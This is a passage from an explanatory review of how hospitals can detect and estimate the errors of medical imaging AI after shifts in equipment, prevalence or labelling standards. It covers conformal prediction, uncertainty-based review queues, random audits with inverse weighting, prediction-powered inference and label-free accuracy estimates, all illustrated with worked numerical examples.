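Lower cancer prevalence explains part of the decline. If the system had recommended biopsies for the same share of cancers and the same share of benign lumps as before, the lower prevalence alone would have cut the share of correct biopsy recommendations from 95% to about 83%. The actual figure was 62%. The images also came from different sources, and lumps were marked differently in the two collections, which changed how the system cropped the images. Sadib and colleagues can't separate these causes. They also had no patient identifiers for the original collection, so images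 of the same person may have appeared in both training and testing, which would make the original results look too good.

The researchers ranked images by disagreement between the networks to test that idea, although it was the weakest of the three scores they compared on the original images. Plain confidence had the best AURC (0.031, compared with 0.045 for disagreement). Confidence might also have worked better on the second collection, but they tested only disagreement there.

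Prevalence would matter even more in ordinary practice, where most thyroid lumps are benign. Sadib and colleagues calculated that if 5% of lumps were cancerous and nothing else changed, only 29% of the biopsy recommendations would be right, compared with 99.95% of the "no biopsy" suggestions.

### Noise, blur and drift over time

Uncertainty can still rank outputs by how likely they are to be wrong after a change of camera, even when accuracy falls. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, trained a network to outline blood vessels in retinal photographs and tested whether its uncertainty identified the pixels it got wrong. On two other collections, one of them photographs of children, the Dice score, which measures overlap with the experts' outlines, fell from 0.79 to 0.73. AUROC_f, which measures how well uncertainty separates wrong pixels from correct ones, changed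 little, from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835.

Artificial noise and blur did much more damage:

| | Clean | Mild noise and blur | Strong noise and blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.764 | 0.517 | 0.186 |
| AUROC_f for pixels | 0.765 | 0.648 | 0.655 |
| Fall in error rate after deferring uncertain pixels | 45.6% | 7.9% | 25.0% |

Maganti points out that AUROC_f fell by only 14% under the strong corruption, while the Dice score fell by 75%. This comparison understates how much the uncertainty score degraded, because a useless score has an AUROC_f of 0.5, not zero. The score lost about 42% of its advantage over chance. Under mild corruption, deferring the uncertain pixels lowered the error rate on the rest by only 7.9%, whereas deferring random pixels would leave it unchanged. The uncertainty map would therefore have helped a reviewer little, even though the outlines were much worse than before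 and the reviewer needed more help.

These results rest on 20 test photographs for the corruption experiment, and 20 and 28 for the other collections. The two experiments also start from different scores on clean images, so only comparisons within each experiment are safe. Testing on pixels also makes it easier for an uncertainty score to do well, because many errors lie along the edges of vessels, which are uncertain in any photograph. The score can therefore keep a good AUROC_f across cameras by marking edges. There is no similar pattern to help the score when a classifier gives one answer per scan.

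*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) reports the most favourable result. The researchers tested a classifier on successive quarters of Mexican COVID-19 records, repeatedly retraining it on new batches and measuring its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. They set an uncertainty threshold that 95% of training cases fell below, and flagged later cases that exceeded it. Performance on the unflagged cases stayed nearly constant over time, and the flagged cases included most of the errors. The staff time needed for checking depends on how many later cases are flagged. The threshold was set so that 5% of training cases exceeded it, but the share could be many times higher after a large drift. A score that flags half of all cases can easily include most of the errors.

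Deferral can also stop helping. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) added simulated cloud, noise and blur to satellite images. As the corruption grew, the benefit of deferring the least confident 10% fell to zero because the models still gave their wrong answers high confidence.

### How conformal prediction works

Unlike the methods above, which rely on past performance, conformal prediction offers a formal guarantee. It returns a set of answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true answer. Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled head scans, called the calibration cases, and wants the set to miss the true answer no more than 10% of the time.

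1. For each calibration case, compute a misfit score, for example one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The score is high when the truth surprised the model.

2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th. In general, with n cases and an error target of α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

3. For a new scan, compute the misfit score that each possible answer would have if it were true.

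4. Return every answer whose score is no higher than the 90th.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.70. The set then includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives "bleed" a probability of 0.90, the set contains only "bleed". If it gives 0.60, the set contains both "bleed" and "no bleed", and the hospital can send the scan to a radiologist.

If the new scan is drawn in the same way as the 99 others, the misfit score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. That score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets.

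This 90% conformal coverage can mislead a hospital because it is an average over both patients and possible calibration samples. The prediction sets could contain the correct answer for nearly everyone with a common condition and almost nobody with a rare one. With 99 calibration cases, an unlucky sample could give a threshold that covers only about 83% of future patients, and a lucky one about 95%.

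The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the answers that nobody reviews. With a yes-or-no question, a set that contains both answers always includes the correct one. If 30% of scans get both answers and the rest get one, all the misses fall among the 70% with a single answer. If misses make up 10% of all scans, the error rate in that group is 10/70, or about 14%. A scan like the earlier case C, where the model gives a wrong answer a score of 0.97, gets only that wrong answer and isn't reviewed.

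### Exchangeable cases and known shifts

Counting ranks works only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning every order of arrival is equally likely. Scans from one hospital in one stable period may be nearly exchangeable. After a switch to a new scanner, the new scans are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the true answers may have high misfit scores more often. If the true answer's misfit score is above 0.70 for 30% of new scans, conformal coverage falls to 70%. The prediction sets look the same as before, so the hospital would discover the drop only from labels.

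Weighting can restore the coverage guarantee when the hospital knows how the mix of inputs has changed. Suppose 80% of the calibration scans came from scanner A and 20% from scanner B, and the threshold covers 95% of patients on A but only 70% on B, for an overall coverage of 90%. If the hospital now takes 60% of its scans on B, coverage drops to 80%. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives each calibration scan from B a weight of 3 and each scan from A a weight of 0.5, so that the calibration set matches the new mix. This raises the threshold enough to bring overall coverage back to 90%.

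Weighting the calibration cases works only if the weights are right. In practice someone has to estimate them, which is much harder for images than for a list of scanner names. If the calibration cases include none from scanner C, no weights can correct for that. Weighting also cannot correct for a new disease or a changed diagnostic standard, because it assumes that the old labels would still be right for the same inputs.

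Only a prediction set that contains every possible answer is guaranteed to include the true one however patients, equipment or practice change, and such a set is useless to the clinician.

### Rare diseases in skin images

Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, show that average coverage and uninformative prediction sets can both hide a failure. They studied models that match images to written descriptions of diseases. They calibrated conformal methods on one collection of skin images and applied them to two others, aiming for 95% coverage.

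On the first new collection, with seven possible diagnoses, one existing method used with a model called BiomedCLIP covered 96.4% of cases overall but only 77.0% of patients with actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin that can become cancerous. With the same model, a standard conformal method covered 91.2% of cases overall but only 19.5% of cases of the diagnosis it covered least.

Akhtar and Tanveer found that the worst-covered diagnosis depended on the model and the new site, so rarity in the original data didn't reliably identify it. A hospital that sets a separate, looser threshold only for the rarest diagnosis could therefore miss the one with the worst coverage. Akhtar and Tanveer's method checks coverage on held-out labelled cases to find weak diagnoses, then uses other labelled cases to set separate thresholds for them. The method can add diagnoses to a set but not remove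 them. A second part of the system rejects images that look too unfamiliar.

This raised BiomedCLIP's coverage of actinic keratosis to 97.0%. But the average set contained 6.27 of the seven diagnoses, compared with 5.95 for the existing method, and the system rejected another 20% of cases. Across all four models, the average set contained 6.71 diagnoses. On the other collection, made up of ordinary clinical photographs rather than skin-microscope close-ups, the average was 4.99 out of five.

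A reviewer can't use such sets to decide which patients to look at first, because nearly every patient gets the full list. Akhtar and Tanveer acknowledge this and attribute it to models that can't tell the diagnoses apart on the new photographs. The size of the sets does at least make it obvious that the tool isn't working, whereas a reader couldn't have seen the problem with actinic keratosis from the existing method's 96.4%.

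Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis also requires enough calibration cases of each one. For 95% coverage of a disease, the counting rule requires at least 19 cases. With fewer, the method has to include that disease in every prediction set.

### Guarantees for the answers that stay with the AI

A hospital that sends doubtful cases to a radiologist usually wants to know how often the AI's other answers are wrong. *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, a February 2024 preprint by Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, addresses this with a method that sorts head CT scans into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups. The user chooses how often the high-risk and low-risk answers have to be right, and the remaining scans go into the uncertain group.

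The method sets the high-risk threshold using a labelled sample of the hospital's own scans. At each possible threshold, it counts the false alarms among the scans above it and calculates an upper confidence limit for their share. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the limit meets the target, provided every higher threshold meets it too. A larger sample can allow a threshold to pass even when the observed share of false alarms is the same. If 5 of 100 scans above a threshold are false alarms, the 95% upper limit is just over 10%, so the threshold fails a 10% target. If 10 of 200 are, the limit is about 8% and the threshold passes.

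Angelopoulos and colleagues used 3,000 labelled scans to set the thresholds and tested them on the other scans from the same series of 9,122. A single cut-off that made the low-risk answers equally reliable gave 233 false alarms, while their method gave 8 but left 14% of scans undecided. They report these false alarms as 45% and 5% of the high-risk group, which implies that the group shrank from about 520 scans to about 160 and that the real abnormalities in it fell from about 285 to about 150. So the high-risk answers became more reliable partly because far fewer scans were labelled high-risk, and the patients who dropped out of that group depend on someone reading the uncertain scans soon.

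The method missed its target of 95% correct low-risk answers on a second set of 827 scans from the same hospital. It achieved 87% to 94%, depending on how it combined the slices of each scan. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the labels. A senior neuroradiologist had examined every scan in this smaller set, while most labels for the larger one came from routine reports, which miss some abnormalities. The thresholds therefore met the target when judged against routine reports but not against a more careful reading. The meaning of the labels changed without any change in patients or equipment, and a hospital that calibrates on ordinary radiology reports takes the same risk.

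### TRUECAM

TRUECAM checks for unfamiliar inputs before the conformal step. Researchers at Vanderbilt and in Hong Kong developed it for pathology models that read digital scans of whole tissue slides, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it in June 2026. Vanderbilt Health illustrates the need for this check with a network trained to recognise African mammals. If the network is shown a jaguar, which lives in South America, it may confidently call the animal a leopard because it cannot answer "unknown".

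The main test covers non-small-cell lung cancer, which pathologists divide into subtypes, mainly adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. TRUECAM adds three stages to an existing model. It rejects slides that fall outside the model's task, removes ambiguous regions from the remaining slides, and uses conformal prediction to abstain when it can't narrow the prediction to one subtype. The preprint *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes a test set for the first stage with 631 slides of other cancers, including bladder and uterine tumours.

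It makes sense to remove these slides first, because a conformal guarantee is meaningless for a bladder tumour when the only possible labels are two kinds of lung cancer. Removing them brings the remaining slides closer to the calibration cases. However, the guarantee holds only if the calibration slides pass through the same filter and the remaining slides are still exchangeable with them. A filter that detects the wrong organ may miss a lung slide with a slightly different stain.

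PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university whose researchers worked on TRUECAM, reports that in computational experiments on existing slides, models with this wrapper were consistently more accurate, robust and fair than the same models without it. A wrapper that can abstain on the hardest slides has an advantage in any comparison of accuracy, so a hospital would also need to see the share of slides on which TRUECAM abstained.

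Earlier work on prostate biopsies shows how large the share of flagged cases can be. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022) tested a cancer detector on unusual types of prostate tissue. Without conformal prediction, the system made 44 errors (25%). With it, the system made 3 errors but flagged 143 cases (80%) as unreliable. If all three errors were among the roughly 35 cases it answered, about 8% of those answers were wrong. Sending most cases to a pathologist was probably right, because the system had not learned to recognize these types of tissue.

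### What each remedy needs

A hospital has three practical defences against shift, and they require very different things. The table shows which kinds of shift each can reveal.

| Remedy | What the hospital needs | New scanner | Changed prevalence | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small local labelled sample | Reference labels for recent cases | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the labels follow the new standard |
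| Check for unfamiliar inputs | The model's internal features, or a separate model | Often | No | Only if the inputs look different |
| Alarm on the share of cases flagged | The uncertainty scores | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |

Only the labelled sample can also be used to correct the probabilities. The number of cases needed depends on the task. In the prostate study, as few as 10 to 49 cases from outside laboratories or scanners were enough to detect a change for the worse. Arithmetic supports this for large failures. If conformal sets miss the correct answer 10% of the time, as designed, four or more misses in 10 cases would occur only about 1% of the time. But if the true miss rate had doubled to 20%, a sample of 10 would show four or more misses only about 12% of the time, so the hospital would probably overlook the change.

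Resetting thresholds takes many more cases. Sadib and colleagues used 200 images to calibrate each version of their thyroid system and another 400 to choose its thresholds. Even so, the threshold for suggesting no biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38 across five repeats on the same collection, because few images had a low probability of cancer. The share sent to a radiologist ranged from 23% to 39%. A hospital with a few dozen labels would do better to correct one or two numbers, such as the prevalence, than to choose new thresholds at very low or very high probabilities.

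Sites can also use a small labelled sample to check the ranking. Maganti suggests measuring AUROC_f on some labelled images at each new site and, if it falls below about 0.70, using the uncertainty only to choose whole images for review. However, AUROC_f ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 across repeated tests on the original collection, so normal variation in a small sample could trigger the rule. Using a small sample also doesn't remove the delay in getting labels, which can last years in breast screening.

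Checks for unfamiliar inputs avoid that delay because they don't use labels. They can catch an infant's scan sent to a tool trained on adults, but they can't detect a fall in prevalence, since each scan may still look ordinary. Their results also depend heavily on the model. Akhtar and Tanveer set their check to refuse about 5% of familiar images. On one collection of clinical photographs, it refused 83% with BiomedCLIP but under 1% with a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which was no better than BiomedCLIP at narrowing down the diagnosis. A low refusal rate may mean that the images are familiar, or that the model doesn't separate them from familiar ones.

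An alarm on the share of flagged cases is the easiest to run. If the thyroid system normally sends 31 of every 100 images to a radiologist, chance would rarely push the number above 40, and a rise to 63 would be obvious within the first hundred images. The hospital would know that something was wrong before any biopsy result came back. More immediately, radiologists with time for only 31 reviews would have to leave the other 32 undone.

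The alarm works only if the threshold stays fixed. A hospital that always reviews the top 20 cases, or a rule that defers a quarter of the pixels in every photograph, flags the same amount even when the scores change, so staff would have to monitor the scores instead. Even with a fixed threshold, some failures have little or no effect on the flagged share. For example, a fall in prevalence would barely change the share of scans on which the five outside networks disagreed with the brain-bleed tool. A model that stays confident on corrupted images, as the satellite models did, may flag no more cases than before.

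## What the checked cases reveal about the unchecked ones

A hospital that checks only its most uncertain AI outputs learns how often those outputs were wrong. It also has to decide whether the unchecked outputs contain few enough errors to accept, and the checked cases are little help with that.

Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs in a month, and staff check the 1,000 most uncertain and find that 250 are wrong. That 25% error rate doesn't apply to the tool as a whole, because staff chose those outputs for being uncertain. The tool's overall error rate is 2.5% only if the other 9,000 outputs contain no errors. If 750 of them are wrong, the overall rate is 10% and staff caught only a quarter of the errors. Staff can't tell which case they are in from the 250 errors they found, because they didn't check the other 9,000 outputs.

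A change in the number of errors staff find is just as hard to interpret. If they find only 150 in the top 1,000 outputs the next month, the tool may have improved, or the uncertainty score may have become worse at finding errors and left 100 more among the unreviewed outputs. The line-of-therapy study forecast the remaining errors from past corrections, but such a forecast is accurate only if unreviewed decisions are wrong as often as reviewed ones of the same kind.

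### A random audit of the unchecked outputs

The simplest remedy is to check a random sample of the other 9,000 outputs. Suppose staff check 300 and find 6 errors, or 2%. If 2% of all 9,000 are wrong, the queue missed about 180 errors. The tool then made about 430 errors in total, a rate of 4.3%, and the queue caught 58% of them.

Six errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the error rate among the unchecked outputs runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, and the other figures vary with it:

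| | Best estimate | If the unchecked rate is at the low end | If it is at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among the 9,000 | 2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Errors the queue missed | 180 | 66 | 387 |
| Overall error rate | 4.3% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Share of errors the queue caught | 58% | 79% | 39% |

So the hospital can't tell whether its queue catches four errors in five or two in five.

An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If 1% of the unchecked outputs were wrong, 300 random checks would find no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If 300 checks find no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which would mean that the queue missed at most 90 errors and caught at least 74% of all errors. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick estimate of the upper bound on the error rate.

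The bound is much weaker for small groups of patients. If 5% of the outputs concern children, the audit will include about 15 of them, and finding no errors among 15 is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. A hospital that is worried about children has to draw a separate, larger sample of their cases.

Missing labels can weaken an audit too. Suppose 30 of the 300 patients moved away or never had the follow-up scan that would settle their case. If staff find 6 errors among the other 270, the full sample could contain 6 to 36 errors, an error rate of 2% to 12%. Replacing the 30 with patients who have complete records would hide the problem, because those may be the patients whose doctors already suspected something.

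Dolin and colleagues suggest using a formal hypothesis test to detect a decline in performance. The hospital first decides how large a decline it can tolerate, then tests whether the actual decline exceeds that limit. For example, if the long-run error rate among unchecked outputs is known to be 2%, staff might raise an alarm whenever they find 11 or more errors in an audit of 300. This rule would cause a false alarm in about 4% of audits and detect a doubling of the error rate about two-thirds of the time. It would usually miss the change described earlier, in which 100 more errors ended up among the unchecked outputs, because staff would find about 9 errors in an audit of 300 instead of 6.

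### Sampling with known probabilities

The estimate of 430 errors combines two samples that staff chose in different ways. Every output in the top 1,000 was certain to be checked, so each error found there counts once. Each of the others had a 1 in 30 chance of being checked, so each error found there stands for 30. The total is 250 × 1 + 6 × 30 = 430. This is inverse weighting, and the general formula is:

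estimated errors = Σ 1/π_i, over all the wrong outputs that staff found

Here π_i is the probability that output i would be checked. The probabilities can differ between outputs, but staff have to record them and use them to select outputs at random. A radiologist who skips a difficult scan in the sample makes the recorded probabilities wrong. Every output also needs some chance of being checked. If staff check only the queue, the other 9,000 outputs have a probability of zero, and weighting the checked outputs can't correct for leaving them out.

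Staff can find more errors by checking higher-ranked outputs at a higher rate. Suppose they check 1 in 10 of the next 1,000 outputs in the ranking and 1 in 40 of the last 8,000, which again makes 300 checks. If they find 6 errors in the first group and 3 in the second, the estimate is 6 × 10 + 3 × 40 = 180 missed errors, as before. At those error rates, the estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random audit, but staff find 9 errors instead of 6.

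It is easy to concentrate too many checks in the first group. If staff made 250 of the 300 checks there and only 50 in the second group, each error found in the second group would count as 160. About half the time, they would find no errors in the second group, and the estimate would leave out the 120 errors there. Otherwise, finding one or two errors would add 160 or 320 to the estimate. The standard error would be nearly twice that of the simple audit.

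Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed a method for choosing the cases one at a time. A second model, called the surrogate, estimates how likely the tested model is to be wrong on each remaining case, and the next case is drawn with a probability proportional to that estimate. The surrogate can learn from each new label before the next draw. Since the probabilities change as labels arrive, the weight for the m-th case is more complicated than 1/π:

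v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

N is the number of cases available, M is the number that people will label, and q_m is the probability of picking that case on the m-th draw. If every remaining case is equally likely to be picked, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1, as in an ordinary average. Without the weights, the method would overestimate the error rate, because it tends to pick cases that are likely to be wrong.

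On two simpler sets of images, this method matched the precision of random sampling with about a quarter of the labels. On a harder set with 100 categories, it needed about half as many labels as random sampling. The tests used everyday images such as clothes and animals, not clinical ones. The method assumes that the model doesn't change during the test and that labels are correct. Retraining the surrogate also requires each label to arrive before the next case is drawn, which is impossible if labels take months, but a surrogate trained only once also worked well.

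The choice of surrogate made a large difference. When Kossen and colleagues used a standard network's own entropy to choose cases, the estimate was worse than with random sampling, because some of the network's worst errors had very low uncertainty. A random forest, a simpler kind of model, outperformed every network they tried as a surrogate in that test, because it made different mistakes. In another test, a measure of disagreement like the epistemic score did worse than entropy. Ambiguous cases also produce errors, so an estimate of the error rate has to include them.

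### Combining predictions with a few labels

Inverse weighting uses only the outputs that people check. Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, also uses predictions for those they don't. In this setting, the prediction f_i is a second model's estimate of the probability that output i is wrong. The estimated error rate is:

(1/n) Σ [f_i + (y_i − f_i) × s_i/π_i]

Here y_i is 1 if output i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and s_i is 1 if staff checked it and 0 otherwise. The first term is the prediction, and the second corrects it using the checked cases.

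Suppose the predictions for the 9,000 unchecked outputs add up to 120 errors. For the 300 audited outputs, they add up to 4, but staff find 6. The predictions were 2 too low in a sample of 1 in 30, so the correction is 2 × 30 = 60, and the estimate is 120 + 60 = 180 errors. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions make the estimate more precise, because the audit then has to measure only the differences between the predictions and the truth.

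The gain may be small for outputs that an uncertainty queue did not select. The outputs that the score marked as doubtful are already in the queue, and if the score gives nearly all the rest the same low risk, using the score as the prediction adds almost nothing. A prediction from another source, such as a different model or the radiologist's report, is more likely to help.

Prediction-powered inference normally uses a simple random sample. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) check uncertain cases more often and use weights to correct for this. The estimate is most precise when the probability of checking a case is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error. For rare mistakes, that size is roughly the square root of the risk, so staff should check an output with a 4% risk about twice as often as one with a 1% risk.

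They tested the method on opinion surveys, census records and protein data. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election, it needed over 85% fewer labels than a plain random sample and about 25% fewer than a random sample combined with predictions. If the plain sample needed 1,000 answers, adding predictions would cut this to about 200, and also choosing whom to ask would cut it to about 150. In the census test, the method needed about 80% fewer labels than the plain sample and over 60% fewer than the sample combined with predictions, so the choice of cases mattered more there.

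These savings may not carry over to a clinical tool that is wrong 2% of the time, because approval ratings are much closer to 50% and demographic data can predict them fairly well. The method also assumes that all cases come from one population and that there are enough labels to use the usual bell-curve interval, which is misleading when there are few errors. With 6 errors in 300 cases, that interval runs from 0.4% to 3.6% instead of 0.7% to 4.3%, and in a plain audit that finds no errors, its width is zero.

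Poor uncertainty scores can also make active sampling worse than random sampling, for the same reason as in the example where each error counted as 160. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their sampling rule with a uniform one:

π = (1 − τ) × π_uncertainty + τ × π_uniform

When they have no past labels to guide the choice of τ, they can set it to any fixed value, and they default to 0.5 when cases arrive one at a time. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimate the best mixture from the size of past errors, then lean further toward uniform sampling in case that estimate is wrong. On the same kind of survey data, they trained the prediction model on few examples to make its uncertainty scores poor. Active sampling then did worse than uniform sampling, while the mixture did better than both. They prove that the mixture is never worse than either,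 but the proof requires large samples and an accurate estimate of the errors.

The most direct application to healthcare is *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, May 2026), from researchers at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The method assumes that a hospital has several AI models that can rate each case, some cheap and some expensive. Within a single budget, it determines which models to use for each case, how much weight to give their ratings and the probability of having an expert label the case.

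They tested it on three healthcare tasks and compared it with active inference using a single model:

| Task | Reduction in interval width |
|---|---|
| Whether AI summaries of laboratory results match the record | About 10% |
| How many patients have an underactive thyroid | Up to about 40% on the smallest budget, 20% on the largest |
| Whether the record supports statements in hospital-course summaries | About 15% on the smallest budgets, close to zero on large ones |

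Brawand and colleagues report interval widths, so the number of labels saved has to be estimated. If width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, a 10% narrower interval corresponds to needing about 19% fewer labels for the same width, and a 40% narrower interval to about 64% fewer. These estimates are rough because the budget may also have to cover the AI ratings. The method also needs an initial set of fully labelled cases, and the comparison leaves out their cost. The laboratory test paired each summary with one correct record and one altered record, so half of the pairs were inconsistent. A hospital would expect a far smaller share from a useful tool.

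If patients or equipment change, the method's uncertainty estimates will be out of date. The estimated error rate will still be right on average, because the sampling probabilities are known, but its interval may become much wider. Brawand and colleagues also warn that poor uncertainty estimates can leave some patient groups with too few checks and hide a decline in performance for those groups.

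### Estimates without any labels

Some methods estimate accuracy from a tool's outputs alone. The simplest averages the tool's confidence over the new cases. If the average is 93%, the estimated accuracy is also 93%. This estimate is correct if the tool is calibrated on those cases.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy from a confidence cut-off instead of an average. Suppose a tool was right on 900 of 1,000 old labelled scans. The hospital finds the confidence level that 900 of those scans exceed, say 0.70. If 840 of the next 1,000 scans exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 84%. The old confidence values don't have to be calibrated, but the relationship between the cut-off and accuracy has to stay the same for the new scans. On benchmarks that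 included ImageNet, Garg and colleagues found these estimates two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOVAL, which corrects a model's confidence separately for each possible answer. This matters when one answer is much more common than another, because models tend to be overconfident about the common answer and underconfident about the rare one. In the example below, a model gives 900 "no bleed" answers and 100 "bleed" answers.

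| | "No bleed" | "Bleed" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 99% | 60% | 95.1% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 80% | 93.5% |
| After subtracting 1.6 points from every output | 97.4% | 58.4% | 93.5% |

The single correction gets the overall figure right but makes the "bleed" figure worse. If 30% of another department's answers are "bleed" and each kind of answer is as accurate as before, the true accuracy there is 90.5%, but the estimate is 85.7%. Separate corrections for each kind of answer would give 90.5%. They also let MOVAL estimate sensitivity and other measures that depend on the kind of error.

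MOVAL also combines several confidence scores. Across six tasks with natural and medical images, it reduced the error in accuracy estimates by 43% for classification in real-world settings and by more than 50% for outlining, compared with earlier methods. These reductions are relative, so 43% could mean that an estimate is off by 4 percentage points instead of 7, or by 12 instead of 21, and only the first would be much use for deciding whether to keep a tool running. MOVAL needs the network's raw outputs and labelled cases from the original setting.

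SUDO tests possible labels for the new cases instead of relying on the tool's stated confidence. In *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024) take a group of new cases with similar scores and temporarily label them all "disease". They train a small classifier to separate these from old cases known to be healthy, and test it on other labelled cases. They then repeat this with the label "no disease" and old cases known to have the disease. If one label produces a much better classifier, that label is probably right for most of the group. If the two classifiers perform equally well, the tool's answers for that group are unreliable.

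Kiyasseh and colleagues report that SUDO identified unreliable predictions on skin images, tissue images and clinical notes, and that it can help people choose between models and detect bias. SUDO measures relative reliability, so it can show which groups of outputs people should check, but it does not directly count the errors.

All of these estimates depend on some relationship from the old labelled cases still holding. Suppose a software update on a scanner smooths away faint bleeds. The tool's average confidence stays at 90%, and 900 of every 1,000 scans still exceed the cut-off of 0.70, but accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%. Both the average and the cut-off method would still estimate accuracy at 90%. MOVAL's separate corrections wouldn't help if the confidence for each answer had stayed the same. SUDO uses old labels to assess the new cases, so it could miss a change in what counts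 as disease.

Failures like this can last for years. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews work on seven models that predict acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but their probabilities became less accurate as the rate of kidney injury and its relationship to patients' data changed. The paper also describes a hypothetical sepsis model trained where 10% of patients have sepsis and used where 20% do. If it still gave everyone a 10% risk and predicted "no sepsis", its average confidence would be 90% but its accuracy would be 80%.

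Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, argues that confidence-based estimates usually overstate performance when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, which is when accurate estimates matter most. Solozobov tested related label-free warning signals on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset, with labels hidden for 30 to 180 days. The signals detected every simulated change that affected the inputs but missed changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. Diseases can't deliberately disguise themselves as fraudsters can, but the same limit applies to clinical AI because no method can detect a change that doesn't affect the data it uses.

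A label-free estimate is therefore more useful when it falls than when it stays the same. A fall from 90% to 84% is a good reason to check a random sample immediately, but an estimate that stays at 90% isn't a good reason to cancel the next audit.

### Labels taken from radiology reports

A hospital can use radiology reports in place of reference labels for nearly every scan. A language model can extract from each report whether the radiologist found a bleed and compare this with the tool's output. Dolin and colleagues include such surrogate labels among the approaches that need more research.

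Even a very accurate language model can distort a low error rate. Suppose the tool is wrong on 180 of 9,000 scans, the reports are all correct, and the language model misreads 1% of them at random. The language model will wrongly mark about 88 correct outputs as errors and miss about 2 real errors. The hospital will count 266 errors instead of 180, a rate of 3% instead of 2%. Staff can reread the 266 reports and remove the false errors, but they won't find cases where the tool and the report were both wrong.

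It is better to treat the extracted labels as predictions and correct them with a random sample. If experts label 300 randomly chosen scans, the extracted labels will show about 9 errors in that sample, while the experts will find 6. Each sampled scan represents 30 scans, so the hospital subtracts 3 × 30 = 90 from the total error count based on extracted labels. This gives an estimate of 176, close to the true 180. With extracted labels this accurate, the hospital needs only about half as many expert labels to match the precision of an audit that uses expert labels alone.

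The bias is harder to remove when the radiologist saw the AI output before writing the report. Suppose the tool misses 100 of 300 bleeds in a year. Radiologists would find 90 of those 100 without the tool, but find only 70 after seeing its "no bleed" result. If they also report all 200 bleeds the tool found, the reports contain 270 bleeds, and the tool's sensitivity appears to be 74% (200 of 270). Its true sensitivity is 67%, and the estimate from reports written without the tool would be 69%.

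The tool can appear to improve while getting worse if radiologists come to trust it more and catch fewer of its misses. Suppose it later misses 120 of 300 bleeds, and radiologists find only 60 of those. The reports will contain 240 bleeds, of which the tool found 180, so its apparent sensitivity rises from 74% to 75% while its true sensitivity falls from 67% to 60%. Trust can also hide false alarms. If a radiologist calls a patch of calcium blood because the tool labeled it a bleed, the tool's mistake will look correct when compared with the report.

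A better language model won't help, because the error is in the report. The experts who label the random sample should therefore read the scans without seeing the tool's output or the original report. Pathology or follow-up imaging should settle their disagreements where possible. This costs more than rereading reports, but the hospital needs it only for the sample. The conformal triage study of head CT scans showed that the choice between routine reports and expert readings can matter even without any influence from the tool.

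### Dividing the review budget

Each random audit check leaves staff with one fewer check for the queue. In the graded audit, the next 1,000 outputs in the ranking contained about 60 errors. If staff had checked 300 of those instead of running a simple random audit, they would have found about 18 errors rather than 6. The audit therefore leaves about 12 more errors uncorrected, out of a total of 430, but it lets the hospital estimate how many errors its queue misses.

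The right audit size depends on how precise that estimate has to be. The table assumes that 2% of the audited outputs are wrong and that the queue has caught 250 errors, as before.

| Random checks | Errors found | Share of all errors the queue caught (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 28% to 92% |
| 300 | 6 | 39% to 79% |
| 600 | 12 | 44% to 73% |
| 1,200 | 24 | 48% to 68% |

An audit of 100 outputs is almost useless for this purpose, and going from 600 to 1,200 adds little for the effort. But a hospital might only need to know that the error rate among unchecked outputs is below some limit. Checking 300 without finding an error is enough for a limit of 1%, and checking 600 is enough for 0.5%.

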